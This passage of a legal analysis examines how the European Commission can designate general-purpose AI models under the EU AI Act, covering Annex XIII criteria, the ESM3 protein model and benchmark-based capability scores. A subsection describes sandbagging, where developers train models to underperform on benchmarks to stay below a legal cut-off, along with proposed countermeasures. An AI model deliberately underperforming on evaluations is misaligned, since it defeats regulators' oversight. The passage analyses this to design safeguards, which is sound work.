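How far the definition restricts designation depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three possibilities:

- The category of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism are examples of categories. But older models can contribute to all of these, so this reading would exclude many of the risks that the law is supposed to cover.
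- The level of risk must be specific to them. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A risk qualifies if that combination is significantly higher for the most advanced models than for others. Older models might give some help to a person who wants to make a chemical weapon, for instance, but the risk would still qualify if the newest models gave much more.
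- The risk must arise from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. Writing text and generating images would count, so the law could cover false statements and large-scale discrimination by ordinary models.

They conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The broadest reading fits poorly with Article 51, which links high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and very large amounts of compute. Those tests would make little sense if the ability to write text were enough to qualify. The broadest reading also conflicts with the code of practice for providers, which describes the relevant capabilities more narrowly.

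Hacker and colleagues would have preferred a broader law, which makes their conclusion more persuasive. Under their reading, a risk that is about equally high in older and newer models does not count as systemic, even if it is very serious, and they acknowledge this drawback. The biases that concern Röttger and colleagues are probably of this kind, because they depend mainly on how many people use a model. On the prevailing reading, then, those biases could not justify designation by themselves.

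Paragraphs 34 and 35 of the GPAI Guidelines support this conclusion. Under paragraph 34, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can show that the model presents no systemic risks by demonstrating that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The evidence the European Commission lists in paragraph 35 includes benchmark results, the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the tools it is likely to use, but not its number of users. If reach alone could create a systemic risk, proof of weak capabilities would not be enough to rule one out.

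Both paragraphs concern providers contesting the presumption, and the Commission does not expressly apply them to designation. Under paragraph 42, it can also accept a provider's arguments and still designate the same model later using Annex XIII. That later designation could be based on impact alone, but it could equally be because the developer has improved the model or new evidence has shown it to be more capable than it first appeared.

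Hacker and colleagues propose amending the Act to remove the difficulty. They would define systemic risk by the scale and spread of the harm, whatever the model's capabilities, and set separate rules on which models must meet the additional duties. Those rules could use training compute, benchmark scores, release date or the provider's size. Lawmakers might still cover only the most advanced models, to spare small companies or to concentrate enforcement, but the Act would no longer imply that other models can't cause systemic harm. As a counterexample to that implication, Hacker and colleagues cite image models well behind the frontier that people have used to create fake nude pictures.

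### Whether "impact" would otherwise be redundant

Supporters of the reach argument can also point out that EU courts prefer interpretations that give every part of a provision some effect. If a model always needs capabilities equal to the leaders', the words "or an impact" seem to add nothing.

The words "or an impact" can add something without making wide reach enough for designation. A model might trail the leaders on general benchmarks but, when connected to the right tools, help an attacker break into computer networks as much as they do. Its impact on a risk associated with the most advanced models would then be equivalent, even though its overall capabilities are not. Qureshi and colleagues reason similarly about ESM3, inferring its high-impact capabilities from how much it could help at particular stages of developing a biological weapon, such as design and testing. They do not try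 to show that it matches leading models overall.

A critic could argue that helping an attacker is itself a capability, in which case the word "impact" in Article 51 would add little. But the reach argument has a similar problem with Article 3's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. If reach alone were enough, that requirement would have no effect on designated models. It is hard to justify disregarding a central part of the definition to give "impact" a separate meaning.

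The objection based on the definition is therefore stronger, but the question is not settled, because in December 2023 the Commission described models with systemic risk as "very capable or widely used". If the Commission designated a mediocre model today only because many people used it, the provider would have a good chance of getting the decision annulled. Reach is safer as a supporting reason, for example when a model is nearly as capable as the leading models and its wide use increases the possible harm.

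### Weighing the seven criteria

The Commission must take all seven criteria in Annex XIII into account, so a decision that ignored one would be vulnerable in court. But the Commission makes an overall assessment, and the criteria have no set weights, so a model does not have to meet all or even most of them.

Low training compute counts against designation but cannot rule it out. Otherwise, the Commission could designate only models that already fall under the compute presumption, and the power could no longer complement the threshold. Compute is also only indirect evidence of capability. When good evaluations show directly that a model matches the most advanced models, its low training compute is little reason to doubt the result. Low compute matters more when the evaluations are limited, or when the developer may have trained the model on the benchmark questions.

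Counting the criteria for and against designation would be misleading because several of them overlap. Compute already combines model size and data set size in a single number, as the European Commission notes in the GPAI Guidelines. A small model's provider who argued against designation by citing its few parameters (point (a)), modest data set (point (b)) and low training compute (point (c)) would therefore largely be making the same point three times. Points (f) and (g) also overlap, because both concern reach.

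The list of criteria is probably exhaustive. The annex refers to "the following criteria", without a phrase such as "among others", and the European Commission's text of Article 52(4) bases designation on criteria in the annex. The same paragraph lets the Commission amend the annex by "specifying and updating" the criteria, a power it would hardly need if it could add new ones in an individual decision. Recital 111 introduces its own list with "such as", but the items are examples of what the annex contains.

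The individual criteria give the Commission more room. Under point (c), it can use the cost, time and energy use of training in place of a compute figure. The lists in points (d) and (e) are open-ended, so the Commission could consider a new kind of capability test under point (e) without amending the annex. A provider's revenue, the use of a model in hospitals or the release of a model's parameters for download would be harder to fit under the criteria, although the Commission could consider the consequences of a release, such as how easily others can adapt the model.

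### Three hypothetical models

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and independent evaluations find it as capable as the leading models. The model has been available for a month and has 200 business customers. The Commission can designate it because the evaluations directly establish equivalent capabilities, even though its compute, size and reach all count against designation. Having few users doesn't rule out designation, because the definition of systemic risk also covers reasonably foreseeable harm to public safety or health.

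The model also meets point (a), so on a literal reading of Article 52(1) the start-up should already have notified the Commission. However, the European Commission takes the view in its GPAI Guidelines that only compute figures trigger the duty to notify until it adopts further benchmarks by delegated act. Whether the start-up had to notify affects when the additional duties begin. If the Commission designates the model under Article 52(4) for equivalent capabilities, they begin when it informs the start-up. If it designates the model because the start-up unlawfully failed to notify, they apply from the moment the model met point (a), and the start-up may have to pay a fine. The Commission would have difficulty blaming the start-up for not notifying, because the start-up followed the Commission's guidelines.

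The outcome is different for a mediocre model with many users. A social network might give its 60 million monthly users in the Union a free assistant built on a model two years behind the leaders, and 40,000 businesses there might also use the model. The business users alone would be four times the number at which the annex presumes a high impact on the market. But the main risks are bias and misinformation, and the most advanced models would probably not make them significantly worse. If the prevailing reading of "specific" is right, these are not systemic risks under the AI Act, and the Commission should not designate the model. The network would still be large enough to fall under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights and elections. Those duties would not apply to the model's developer if it were a separate company.

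A model may match the most advanced ones when the Commission designates it, but be far behind several competitors eighteen months later. The designation does not lapse, but the provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The provider can cite the arrival of much better models as a new fact and argue that the level of risk its own model poses is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

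This is an awkward argument for the Commission to accept, because the model can still do everything that led to its designation. Article 52(5) gives the Commission some discretion, since it must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess. If the model has since gained many users, the Commission can also argue that its impact remains equivalent even though its capabilities no longer are. That argument is more plausible here than for the social network's assistant, but it is open to the same objection under Article 3(65). If the Commission had waited eighteen months to act, it would have had to rely on that argument from the start.

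## Size, data and modality, and the rule that a model must be general-purpose

The first four criteria in Annex XIII describe the model itself: its size, its training data, its training compute, and the kinds of data it takes in and produces. The Commission can assess most of this from the provider's technical documentation. According to the Commission's FAQ, providers of general-purpose models must record the architecture, training data, compute and energy use there, and the AI Office can request the documentation. Many open-source developers are exempt from this duty, so for an open-weight model the Commission may start with an exact parameter count but only an estimate of the compute.

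### Parameters and data

Criterion (a) is "the number of parameters of the model", but a mixture-of-experts model has both a total number of parameters and a smaller number that are active for a given token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters, the formula 6 × P × D gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the threshold. Using the total would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times too much, and would make the compute presumption wrongly appear to apply.

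The active parameter count is right for estimating compute, but it understates the model's size because all 600 billion parameters store what the model learned in training. The annex does not specify which count to use, so the Commission should ask for both. If a model has a high total count but low training compute, that is a reason to examine it more closely.

Parameter counts indicate ability best when the models were trained in the same way. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), compared 15 language models on a scale of general ability. Among Meta's Llama 3 models, the average score rose from 1.61 with 1 billion parameters to 3.73 with 405 billion. But a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.68, and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters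 scored 4.40. A small model can therefore match or beat one many times its size if it is trained on better data.

That makes criterion (b), "the quality or size of the data set", important for models below the threshold. A token count measures only the size of a data set, not its quality. Even the size can be ambiguous, because developers often train on the same data more than once. The largest version of the protein-design model ESM3 was trained on 771 billion unique tokens but processed about 1.8 trillion during training. Its tokens also represent positions in a protein rather than pieces of words, so neither figure is comparable with a chatbot's.

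ESM3 also shows how much the content of the training data matters. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) compares how well two versions of the model, trained with the same compute, predict the effects of mutations on proteins. The training data for the freely downloadable version was filtered as a safety measure, while the other version's was not. For viral proteins, the correlation between prediction and measurement fell from 0.28 without the filter to 0.17 with it, no better than a simple baseline. For other proteins, it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. The first three criteria, read as plain counts, would hardly distinguish these two versions.

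### Compute and its substitutes

Criterion (c) lets the Commission consider cost, time and energy use instead of a FLOP figure, which helps when a provider has not disclosed its compute or the Commission doubts the provider's figure.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, draws 1 kilowatt including cooling, and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours, costs $14 million and uses 7 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If a provider used that much electricity on such chips for a training run but declared only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the declared compute would explain only 40% of the electricity, and the Commission would have good reason to ask what the rest was used for.

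Each substitute can mislead when used alone:

- Energy use depends on the hardware. With 5 gigawatt-hours, the chips in the example perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, but chips twice as efficient perform 1.4 × 10^25. The same electricity bill could put a model on either side of the threshold.
- Cost depends on rental prices and on what the developer includes. One company may report only the final training run, while another adds salaries and failed experiments.
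- Training time means little without the number of chips. The run in the example takes 29 days on 10,000 chips and more than nine months on 1,000.

### Modalities

The compute threshold is the same for every kind of model, although developers in some fields use much less compute than chatbot developers. EvolutionaryScale said it believed no one had ever used more compute to train a biological model than it used for ESM3. That was just over 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold, so a model can lead its field and still be far below it.

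Criterion (d) allows for this by referring to separate state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality. The annex gives no figures for them, so the Commission would have to justify a standard in each decision or set one by delegated act.

The number of modalities is a poor guide to capability. A small model may accept text, images and audio but handle all three badly. The number also depends on how one defines a modality. ESM3, for example, has seven input tracks, but all of them describe proteins.

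### Only general-purpose models qualify

The Commission can designate a model only if it meets the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). A specialised model that doesn't meet the definition can't be designated, however capable or dangerous it is, even if it does well on these criteria. Article 51 classifies only general-purpose models, and Annex XIII, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, opens by referring to determining that "a general-purpose AI model" has equivalent capabilities or impact.

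The Act sets no test for the "significant generality" or the wide range of tasks that this definition requires, so the European Commission gives an indicative criterion in the GPAI Guidelines. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language (as text or audio) or images or video from text. Computer code counts as text.

The compute figure comes from Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should be considered general. Under the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, a one-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that no other modality gives such a wide range of capabilities. It included image and video generation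 because models can produce many kinds of visual content from text prompts.

The Commission's consultation draft set a threshold of 10^22 FLOP and a rebuttable presumption that models meeting the test were general-purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The Commission raised the threshold to 10^23 because its examples below that figure were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it thought unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. It also replaced the presumption, which a provider would have had to disprove, with an "indicative criterion" that leaves the Commission to make more of the case itself.

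The test has exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model may use 10^24 FLOP and produce text, but it isn't general-purpose if it can do nothing else competently. A model that fails the test can still be general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

The models most relevant to the designation power easily meet this requirement. A chatbot trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, exceeds the compute figure by a factor of 40 and generates language. The requirement is harder to apply to specialised scientific models.

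### Measuring generality directly

Burden and colleagues propose testing what a model can do instead of relying on compute and modality. An assessor first decides which model to test and which tools it may use, then excludes any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions can be text, speech or a few worked examples.

The assessor tests the remaining models in four areas, which the study selects from a longer list of 14 cognitive abilities:

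- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The proposed test battery, ADeLe, contains more than 16,000 questions, each rated for how much it demands of each ability. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. When measuring one ability, the assessor discards questions that demand more of another, so that difficult wording, for example, does not lower a model's score for logic. Burden and colleagues also want to calibrate the scale against people, so that only about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. Calibrating the highest levels would require far too many participants, so the researchers suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

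Finally, the assessor combines the scores, either by averaging them or by requiring a pass in a set number of areas, such as three of the four. The study leaves the pass mark to the authorities but suggests that an average of about 4.0 fits what regulators would expect of a general-purpose model. This is too strict judging by the study's own results, in which only four of the 15 models averaged 4.0 or more. GPT-4o, which the study names as an example of a truly general-purpose model, averaged 3.90. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 3.73, so a pass mark of 4.0 would exclude it from the general-purpose rules even though its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for presuming systemic risk.

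A pass mark of 3.5 would admit eight of the models, including both of these. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it has reason to keep the pass mark low and use the later equivalence test to select the most advanced ones.

### The case of ESM3

ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. During training, the developers hid parts of this information and the model learned to fill them in. A scientist can therefore specify some of these properties and have the model generate the others. EvolutionaryScale used it to design a new protein whose sequence was only 58% similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein, and the new protein was also fluorescent.

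Qureshi and colleagues argue that a model like this could count as general-purpose. It can generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, and label functions, and other software can build on all of these. The Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough. The European Commission has said in its questions and answers that a model can achieve significant generality within a single modality "if the modality is flexible enough", but its examples were text, audio, images and video.

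The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII(d) also helps their case, since legislators would have had little reason to include it if no model that handles such sequences could be general-purpose. But the mention would still matter if ESM3 were excluded, because a language model can also read and write protein sequences, and the Commission could consider that ability when deciding whether to designate it. The annex therefore shows that legislators were concerned about biological capabilities, but not that they regarded a protein-only model as general-purpose.

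The GPAI Guidelines are a bigger obstacle. The Commission's reasons for choosing language concern human language, which ESM3 does not generate in any ordinary sense. Users can prompt ESM3 with function keywords, which Hayes and colleagues derived from written descriptions of proteins, so Qureshi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that it receives no human-language input at any stage. Still, choosing keywords from a fixed vocabulary is very different from conversation. The Commission also lists a model for weather patterns or physical systems as outside the scope, and Qureshi and colleagues consider this a close match for ESM3. But that example depends on the model being competent only at a narrow set of tasks, and whether this is true of ESM3 is in dispute.

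Burden and colleagues' approach would probably exclude ESM3 too. ESM3 accepts flexible prompts, but it would be hard to test its verbal comprehension or quantitative reasoning through proteins, and passing in only one area would not be enough.

Qureshi and colleagues hold that Article 51(1)(b) enables the Commission to designate ESM3 despite its low compute, but also that the Act does not meaningfully regulate the model at present. Both can be true because only general-purpose models can be designated, and ESM3 does not qualify under the Commission's current reading of that term. This result is somewhat arbitrary, because a single model that combined ESM3's abilities with those of a competent chatbot would easily count as general-purpose, even though it might be no more capable in biology.

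### Which version used 10^24 FLOP

Qureshi and colleagues also misstate the training compute of the open version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which they focus on because anyone can download it. They give the figure as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP on 771 billion tokens and conclude that even the smallest version exceeds the Commission's figure of 10^23 by an order of magnitude. But the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the Commission's figure.

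The figure belongs to the largest version. Hayes and colleagues said so in their 2024 preprint, and the supplement to the published paper lists the compute for each size:

| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^23 FLOP | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1.4 billion | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | About 1/37 | Free download |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | About 1/4 | Through the company's interface |
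| Large | 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | About 11 times | Through the company's interface |

The open version therefore fails both parts of the indicative criterion, and would have fallen short of even the draft's threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It has more than the billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98, but the recital also requires a large amount of data. Its 320 billion tokens are about a fiftieth of what the Commission's compute figure implies for a model of that size.

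The evidence that ESM3 is at the frontier also comes mainly from the large version. Hayes and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, the large version solved 66% of a set of difficult design tasks, compared with 19% for a 1.4-billion-parameter version. The open version was also trained on filtered data, which Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss. The legal case for designation is therefore strongest for the large version, which users can reach only through an interface with safety filters, and weakest for the open version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most.

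### Whether biological tools add much risk

Even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, the Commission would have to show that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of how much ESM3 could help at each stage of weapon development are subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than empirical measurements.

They also report the contrary view of Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think current biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to add to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool can increase the risk by making some stages easier, even if others remain difficult. This is plausible but does not show how large the increase is, and a designation based on documentation alone would be easy to contest.

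### Four remedies

Qureshi and colleagues think the easiest short-term remedy is for the Commission to read "generality" and "distinct tasks" broadly enough to cover ESM3, then designate it directly under Article 51(1)(b). The Guidelines do not prevent this, because they are not binding and allow exceptions. But EU courts expect the Commission to justify departures from its own published guidelines, and a provider could fairly object that it had relied on them.

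For that reason it makes sense to combine this with their second proposal, as they prefer, and revise the Guidelines. The Commission could do so without the other institutions, by dropping the language requirement, adding an exemption to it, or introducing a test of generality within a specialised field. If it dropped the language requirement but kept 10^23 FLOP, then on the corrected compute figures the large version of ESM3 would meet the criterion but the open version would not. A chess or weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP would also meet it, and the Commission would have to exclude each such model as narrow. A test of generality within a field could cover the open version of ESM3 too, provided the Commission did not also apply the compute figure.

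The third proposal is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would remove the obstacle completely but would require a full legislative procedure. Lawmakers would also have to extend the duties in Article 55, which apply only to providers of general-purpose models.

The last option is to use other EU laws. The EU's export regulation for dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, covers some biotechnology but does not list the parameters of biological AI models. Adding them would restrict transfers out of the EU but not misuse within it. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest including risk assessments for biological tools in the proposed EU Biotech Act, which would avoid the question of whether a protein model is general-purpose.

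## Benchmarks, autonomy and tools as evidence of capability

Of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, only criterion (e) directly concerns how well a model performs, and it will usually matter most for a model trained below the compute threshold. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it covers "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can use it to compare many models. An evaluation can be much less standardised. For example, security experts might spend a week trying to make a model break into a test network.

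The first item on the list is the number of tasks a model can do without additional training. Testers give the model an instruction and leave its parameters unchanged. The count depends on how they divide up tasks, since translation among 20 languages could be one task or, if each direction between two languages is counted separately, 380. The next item, adaptability to new and distinct tasks, is how well a model performs on tasks unlike those it was trained on, such as playing an unfamiliar game.

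Autonomy is how much work a model can complete without human help. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, describes the research group METR's time horizon measure. METR records how long skilled people need for various tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

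The Act does not define scalability. The term could mean how much a model improves when it has more computation during use, or how easily someone can run thousands of copies at once. Either would increase the harm a capable model could do, so the Commission has reason to examine both.

The last item is access to tools. A model with a web browser and a command line can do things that it cannot do in a chat window, and customers can add such tools after release. The Commission should therefore consider the tools users can readily connect, as well as those in the provider's product. Some benchmarks test tool use and autonomy together. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in simulations, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

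The European Commission says on its AI Act Service Desk, a public help site, that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating the models that underlie AI agents. Agents are systems that take in information from their environment and act on it, for example by calling other programs. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. Autonomy cannot be enough alone, because Article 51 still requires a model to match the most advanced ones. But it could decide a close case, such as a model that scores slightly below the leading models on exam questions but completes equally long tasks unaided.

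### Combining benchmarks into one score

The annex does not explain how to combine results when a model does well on some benchmarks and badly on others. The proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues is the most detailed answer so far. They would have a group of experts from several disciplines help choose benchmarks that meet five conditions:

- The field generally accepts the benchmark. Signs of this include more than 100 citations or regular use in developers' own comparisons.
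- It measures general capabilities, or adds a skill that the other benchmarks do not cover.
- It is not saturated, which would mean that the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score.
- Its questions are public, so that providers can test their own models.
- It is affordable. As a rough guide, it should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days.

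They suggest six benchmarks and used four of them in their trial. The weights in the table come from the calculation explained below.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects, with ten possible answers | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes | 3.27 |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | 2.30 |
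| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 of 500 tasks | Repairing software as an agent | Not used |
| MLE-bench Lite | Machine-learning engineering as an agent | Not used |

Principal components analysis combines each model's four or six benchmark results into a single capability score. Each model can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component, and a model's position along that direction is its capability score.

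The analyst first puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary. The score is then

Score = sum over all benchmarks of w × (x − m) / s

where x is the model's result, m the mean, s the standard deviation, and w the benchmark's weight in the first component.

Here is an invented example with three models and three benchmarks. All results are percentages.

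| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean (m) | Standard deviation (s) | Weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 14.1 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 24.5 | 0.55 |
| Programming | 40 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 16.3 | 0.55 |
| Capability score | −2.24 | 1.12 | 1.12 | | | |

Knowledge has a slightly larger weight because it correlates more strongly with the other two benchmarks than they do with each other. The component accounts for 83% of the variation in the results. Model B's score is 0.63 × 10/14.1 for knowledge, plus zero for mathematics, plus 0.55 × 20/16.3 for programming, which comes to 1.12.

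If the authority chose B as its reference model, the cut-off would be 1.12. Model C would meet it exactly and A would fall far short. Yet C scores 30 points higher than B in mathematics and 20 points lower in programming. These differences cancel out because programming results vary less among the three models, so each programming point counts for more. The weights depend on how much results vary within the sample, not on how useful or dangerous an ability is.

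### Results of the trial

With 33 models and four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 69% of the variation, and the next two for 18% and 6%. The formula, with results entered as fractions, was

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o's results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 give a score of 0.98, which matches the published cut-off of 0.99 apart from rounding. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, although its training compute was nearly four times the Act's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 1.83.

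Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The second stage would require 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH, and only the remaining models would take the expensive agent tests. These thresholds are illustrative. On the trial data, the first stage would have removed 19 of the 33 models, and the second would have removed three more if models had to pass both of its tests. All nine models that reached GPT-4o's overall score would have remained.

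The ranking was also tested for sensitivity to small changes using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result gave a tau of 0.97. Removing any one benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and keeping only two benchmarks gave a tau between 0.80 and 0.88.

Even when the ranking of models is stable, small errors can change which models reach the cut-off. Errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark typically change a model's overall score by about 0.13, and Mistral Large missed the cut-off by 0.05. Three or four more correct answers to the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have raised its score above the cut-off. The Commission would need repeated runs and a margin of error before it relied on such a small difference.

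The trial has two larger weaknesses. It included no agent benchmarks, so it did not measure autonomy or tool use, which the Commission thinks could be decisive. Some of the data are also clearly wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as scoring 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing results statistically, which may explain this one, and they say a real assessment would have to be much more rigorous.

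They also offer a simpler version, in which the authority scales every benchmark from 0 to 1 and averages the results, using weights it can set itself. On the trial data, a plain average of the four results puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. This version would be easier to defend in court because the Commission could explain its weights, and adding a model to the sample would not change them.

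At each six-monthly update, the authority would replace saturated benchmarks and revise the testing instructions, possibly with the help of the expert group. It would set the cut-off between the weakest model in the leading group and the strongest model outside it.

### When a developer wants a low score

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but a legal cut-off gives them a reason to underperform deliberately, known as sandbagging. A developer could train its model to do worse on a benchmark, or run the test badly. Under the trial formula, a model 0.1 above the cut-off would need to lose only slightly more than three percentage points on GPQA-diamond to fall below it.

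Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several safeguards. Providers would not be allowed to train on the test questions, either to raise or to lower their scores, and statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose those that did. The authority would specify the prompts, settings and number of runs, and could keep some questions secret. If the authority obtained substantially better results than a provider while using the methods the provider claimed to have used, the authority's results would prevail.

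They also expect developers to worry about their reputations, because a low score makes a model look bad to customers. This safeguard is weaker, since a developer could advertise excellent results from its own tests while submitting poor ones to the authority, and customers might never see the official score. Still, the Commission could compare the two sets of results, and an unexplained gap would be a good reason to investigate. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that agent tests are harder to protect, because a developer has many more ways to run them badly.

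### Tests of risk

General ability is an imperfect guide to danger, since a model less capable than the leading ones can still be dangerous and a highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk. Vanschoren, who also worked on the capability score, therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that would take account of both general capabilities and harmful tendencies found with safety benchmarks.

All models would first take inexpensive capability tests and short checks for manipulation and loss of control. Those that reached a minimum level of capability, raised concerns in the checks or were meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would then face more demanding tests. These would cover cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

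The available tests vary in quality and maturity. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only a narrow problem, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI model tries to persuade another to hand over money, but its success may not predict how well it would persuade a person.

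Safety benchmarks also differ in how directly they measure capability, which matters under Annex XIII. A test of whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw measures capability, so the result fits criterion (e) easily. Refusing harmful requests depends largely on a model's safeguards. AI Luminate, for example, tests how models respond to dangerous or illegal requests in 12 categories, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. A weak model can fail such a test simply because its developer neglected safety training.

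A model's poor record of refusing harmful requests should count for little in a designation, because the annex refers to evaluations "of capabilities". The Commission already disregards good safeguards when a provider contests its classification, so treating bad safeguards as proof that a model matches the leading ones would be inconsistent. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more useful. Recital 111 also calls for benchmarks that predict systemic risk as well as general capability, and a mathematics exam predicts systemic risk only indirectly.

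### How a composite index places current models

Epoch AI runs a larger version of the single-score approach, using the method of Ho and colleagues. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected result on a benchmark:

Expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50% on the benchmark. Epoch estimates all three values together from the available results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

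Epoch's method can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as each model has at least four results between 10% and 90%, while the JRC method needs a result for every model on every benchmark. Epoch also reports a 90% interval for each score, which would help the Commission judge whether a model near a cut-off is really below it.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 on Epoch's index on 23 October 2026, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had about the same score. A cut-off of 166 set in October would have been eight points below the best model within a month. According to Epoch, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, so a modest gap in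 scores can mean a large difference in autonomy.

A model's score can also change when the model has not, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. Fable 5.1 had 164 points when Lee compared it with GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 166 in October. A cut-off tied to a reference model would therefore work better than a fixed number, since the reference model's score would be recalculated too.

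The forum post *General capability* raises the more basic objection that the distances between scores depend on the assumptions in the statistical model, as they do with IQ. This matters little if the Commission only asks whether a model scores at least as high as the reference, but more if it wants to call a model equivalent despite a small shortfall, because it then has to explain how small the shortfall really is.

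A model's overall score can hide large differences between subjects. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 and scored 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. Another composite, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rated it bad at software engineering. If the Commission used an index, it would also need the subject scores, especially for skills closely linked to a systemic risk.

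### Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

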